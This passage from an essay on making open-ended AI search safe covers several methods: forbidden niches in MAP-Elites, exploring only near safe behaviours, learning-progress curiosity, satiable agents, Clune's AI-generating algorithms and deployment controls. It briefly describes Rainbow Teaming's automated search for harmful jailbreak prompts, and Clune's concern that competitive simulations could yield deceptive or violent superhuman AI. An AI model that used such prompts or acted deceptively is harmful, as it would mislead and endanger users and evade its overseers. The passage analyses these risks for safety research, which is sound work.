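People can only select among artifacts that already exist. Selection comes too late if testing a candidate is dangerous, as with a control program that might wreck a robot. A designer may therefore want to keep the search out of some regions. In principle, the search could still continue forever, just as there are still endlessly many whole numbers after the odd ones are removed.

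Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem selective discovery and propose a test based on MAP-Elites. It would use a setup from an earlier project, in which the program evolves images and each cell of the grid is a category that an image-recognition network can identify. The test would work as follows:

1. The researchers give the algorithm a list of wanted niches and a list of unwanted ones.
2. The algorithm decides which stored images to favour as parents.
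3. It succeeds if it fills the wanted niches with high-scoring images and never finds a high-scoring image for an unwanted one.

The algorithm might use the relationships between categories, for example by avoiding parents that resemble something on the unwanted list. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler test, in which novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying out a robot that crashes into a wall. Neither test seems to have led to a published experiment since 2020, at least not one that is easy to find, so nobody yet knows how much such a ban would reduce novelty.

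How much a limit hinders the search probably depends on how many stepping stones lie in the forbidden region. On Picbreeder, a racing car descended from an image that looked like an alien face. A ban on faces might have prevented the car and everything that users later evolved from it. The proposed test is slightly less restrictive because it forbids only high-scoring solutions. A crude face that the network scored low could still become an ancestor of the car.

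The designer also has to draw the region correctly. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) points out that a search can produce great variety according to one behaviour descriptor and little according to another. Bans also depend on the descriptor. If it records only where a robot stops, a designer can forbid the squares beside the walls, but the robot could still hit a wall at full speed, bounce off and stop in a permitted square.

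Sheth and colleagues suggest the reverse approach of exploring only near behaviours already known to be safe. If the permitted region never grows, the search may soon run out of interesting things to find. It can go further if each behaviour that proves safe becomes a new starting point. Suppose a safety score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between behaviours, and a tested behaviour scores m above the minimum safe score. Every behaviour within a distance of m/L must also be safe. With m = 0.6 and L = 2, the search can move up to 0.3 in any direction, test again and continue.

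This can take the search a long way without an unsafe test, but the guarantee depends on L. A slightly faster robot is plausibly only slightly more dangerous, but deleting one line can turn a safe computer program into a dangerous one, so there may be no useful value of L for programs. The tests must also be accurate. If each one has a 1% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe starting point, the chance of at least one such error in 100 tests is 63%.

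Researchers sometimes want to search the forbidden region, as in Rainbow Teaming, which searches for harmful prompts. This is reasonable if they can contain what they find, which is easier with text than with a robot.

### Curiosity that fades

A search can also make its interest in each task temporary by using learning progress, as OMNI did. If pᵢ(t) is the agent's success rate on task i at time t, its learning progress over the last k steps is

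LPᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t − k).

The program then divides the agent's practice in proportion to its progress, as in this made-up example:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walk on flat ground | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Jump over small gaps | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Climb stairs | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 20% |
| Climb an impassable wall | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

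The agent ignores both the task it has mastered and the one it can't learn. Once it can jump over gaps reliably, its progress on that task will also fall to 0, and it will spend more time on the stairs. In practice, an agent must also try every task occasionally to detect when one has become learnable.

An agent rewarded for its learning progress can be satisfied on any single task. The rewards for a task add up to the final success rate minus the initial one, which is never more than 1. The agent can't earn extra by forgetting a skill and relearning it, because the loss cancels the gain. (It could if the program counted any change, up or down, as progress.) But each new task offers up to 1 more, so if new tasks keep appearing, the total has no limit and the agent is never satisfied overall.

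Limiting the search this way reduces novelty only slightly and may even increase it. In Zhang and colleagues' Crafter experiment, agents learned far more tasks when learning progress guided their practice than when they practised at random.

Fading curiosity has a serious flaw as a safety measure, however, because the curiosity fades only after the agent has become competent. An agent learning to break into computers would find the task most rewarding while improving fastest. It would lose interest once it could break in reliably, but it would keep the skill. Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from fixating on one task, but the designer needs some other way to exclude dangerous tasks.

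### Satiable agents in changing worlds

Giving each agent a set point limits what it seeks. Evolution is evidence that these limits need not reduce the novelty the process produces, but it doesn't show how to build a program in which the set points continue to restrain the agents.

Existing experiments each cover only part of the question. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could keep quantities near their set points, but their simulations had fixed rules. POET kept changing its courses, but it trained its walkers to score as high as possible. A combined experiment could give the walkers an energy level to maintain and a reward that stops growing once they have enough. Researchers would need to check whether the walkers still stopped at their set points after thousands of iterations, and whether POET kept producing new courses that they could solve. Forked runs would suit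 this well because half of the copies could keep the ordinary reward for comparison.

To approximate the move from simulation to the real world inexpensively, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in one simulator and testing them in another, such as POET's obstacle courses with different physical constants. Researchers could also use this method to test set points. If gravity were stronger, for instance, walking would use more energy. An agent with a well-designed set point would eat more to compensate and then stop, while one with a badly designed set point might never stop eating.

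Even a successful result would apply only to the agents' appetites, and not to their numbers or their methods.

### Clune's case for going ahead

When Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, he called them more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. His largest concern was that the approach is meant to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence superior to our own. He thought designers would have less control over such an AI's values, and that a simulated world based on ruthless competition could produce one that was violent or deceptive. Somebody might build such a world anyway if it were the fastest route, or if people believed it was. He also worried that the process might create large numbers of virtual agents capable of suffering, a harm that limits designed to protect people would not prevent.

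He nevertheless published the idea and asked for more investment in it. He believes technology has done more good than harm, although he admits general AI could be an exception. He also thinks society is better off knowing about the risks, and that if this approach turns out to be the fastest, people will pursue it anyway. He wanted researchers in the field to work on safety themselves and to stay in constant contact with safety researchers.

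The claim of inevitability is the easiest part to challenge. Someone who says a technology is coming anyway while asking for money to develop it helps make the prediction come true. Societies can also hold back. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Clune could answer that this is weak evidence that governments and companies would show restraint with AI, because general AI offers commercial and military advantages and a cloned person offers neither. But that answer supports enforceable limits more than speeding up the research.

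### Open-endedness as a defence

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-ended discovery is not only a source of risk but also essential for managing the risks of superhuman AI. They compare it to the way societies develop new norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A superhuman AI will create problems that nobody foresaw.
2. A fixed set of safety measures can't handle every unforeseen problem.
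3. People will therefore need a process that keeps finding new solutions, which is an open-ended process.

They want "anti-fragile" safety measures, which get stronger with each failure. They also want researchers to develop safety and open-endedness together, and say nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system without solving the main safety problems. Among other things, they worry that two open-ended processes could interact in a way that stops both, leaving society unable to respond to new dangers. By this reasoning, a limit that ended discovery altogether could itself be a safety risk.

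The second step has some experimental support. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model to resist the prompts that Rainbow Teaming had found, a new search still found other prompts that worked.

A critic can accept all three steps and still reject a superhuman, open-ended AI. Human science and law are already open-ended, so they could supply the new solutions, perhaps with help from AI systems that have narrow tasks. Society could also avoid the problem by delaying superhuman AI until defences improve. Supporters of open-ended AI can reply that human institutions may be too slow once a superhuman AI exists. However, a defence that learns from failure works only if people survive the failure, so safety measures against an irreversible catastrophe have to work the first time.

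### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety work must come before the large-scale deployment of open-ended agents. They want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and companies to test their oversight before release. In one passage they go much further and call for researchers to address the risks before further development, but elsewhere they say they don't want to restrict development broadly. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, says that safety research must advance alongside capabilities.

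Some researchers think that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long, open-ended process, and that groups can make failures worse. They also answer those who doubt that anyone can constrain open-ended systems, arguing that identifying risks early may at least prevent harmful failures and excessive regulation later.

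Their own formula raises a harder objection. If no safety judgment made today covers every later artifact, the safety work is never finished. Some faults also appear only in real use, as Yue found when she moved from a test inbox to her own. Taken literally, the demand to finish safety work before deployment could therefore rule out deployment forever.

A limit on open-ended search is more workable if it requires controls that keep working after release. For example, before connecting an agent to a real inbox, a developer could make sure that the owner can stop it from a phone, and that separate software, rather than an instruction in the agent's memory, blocks it from deleting an email without approval. The developer could then allow a short period of use, check how the agent has changed, and extend the period only if the controls still work.
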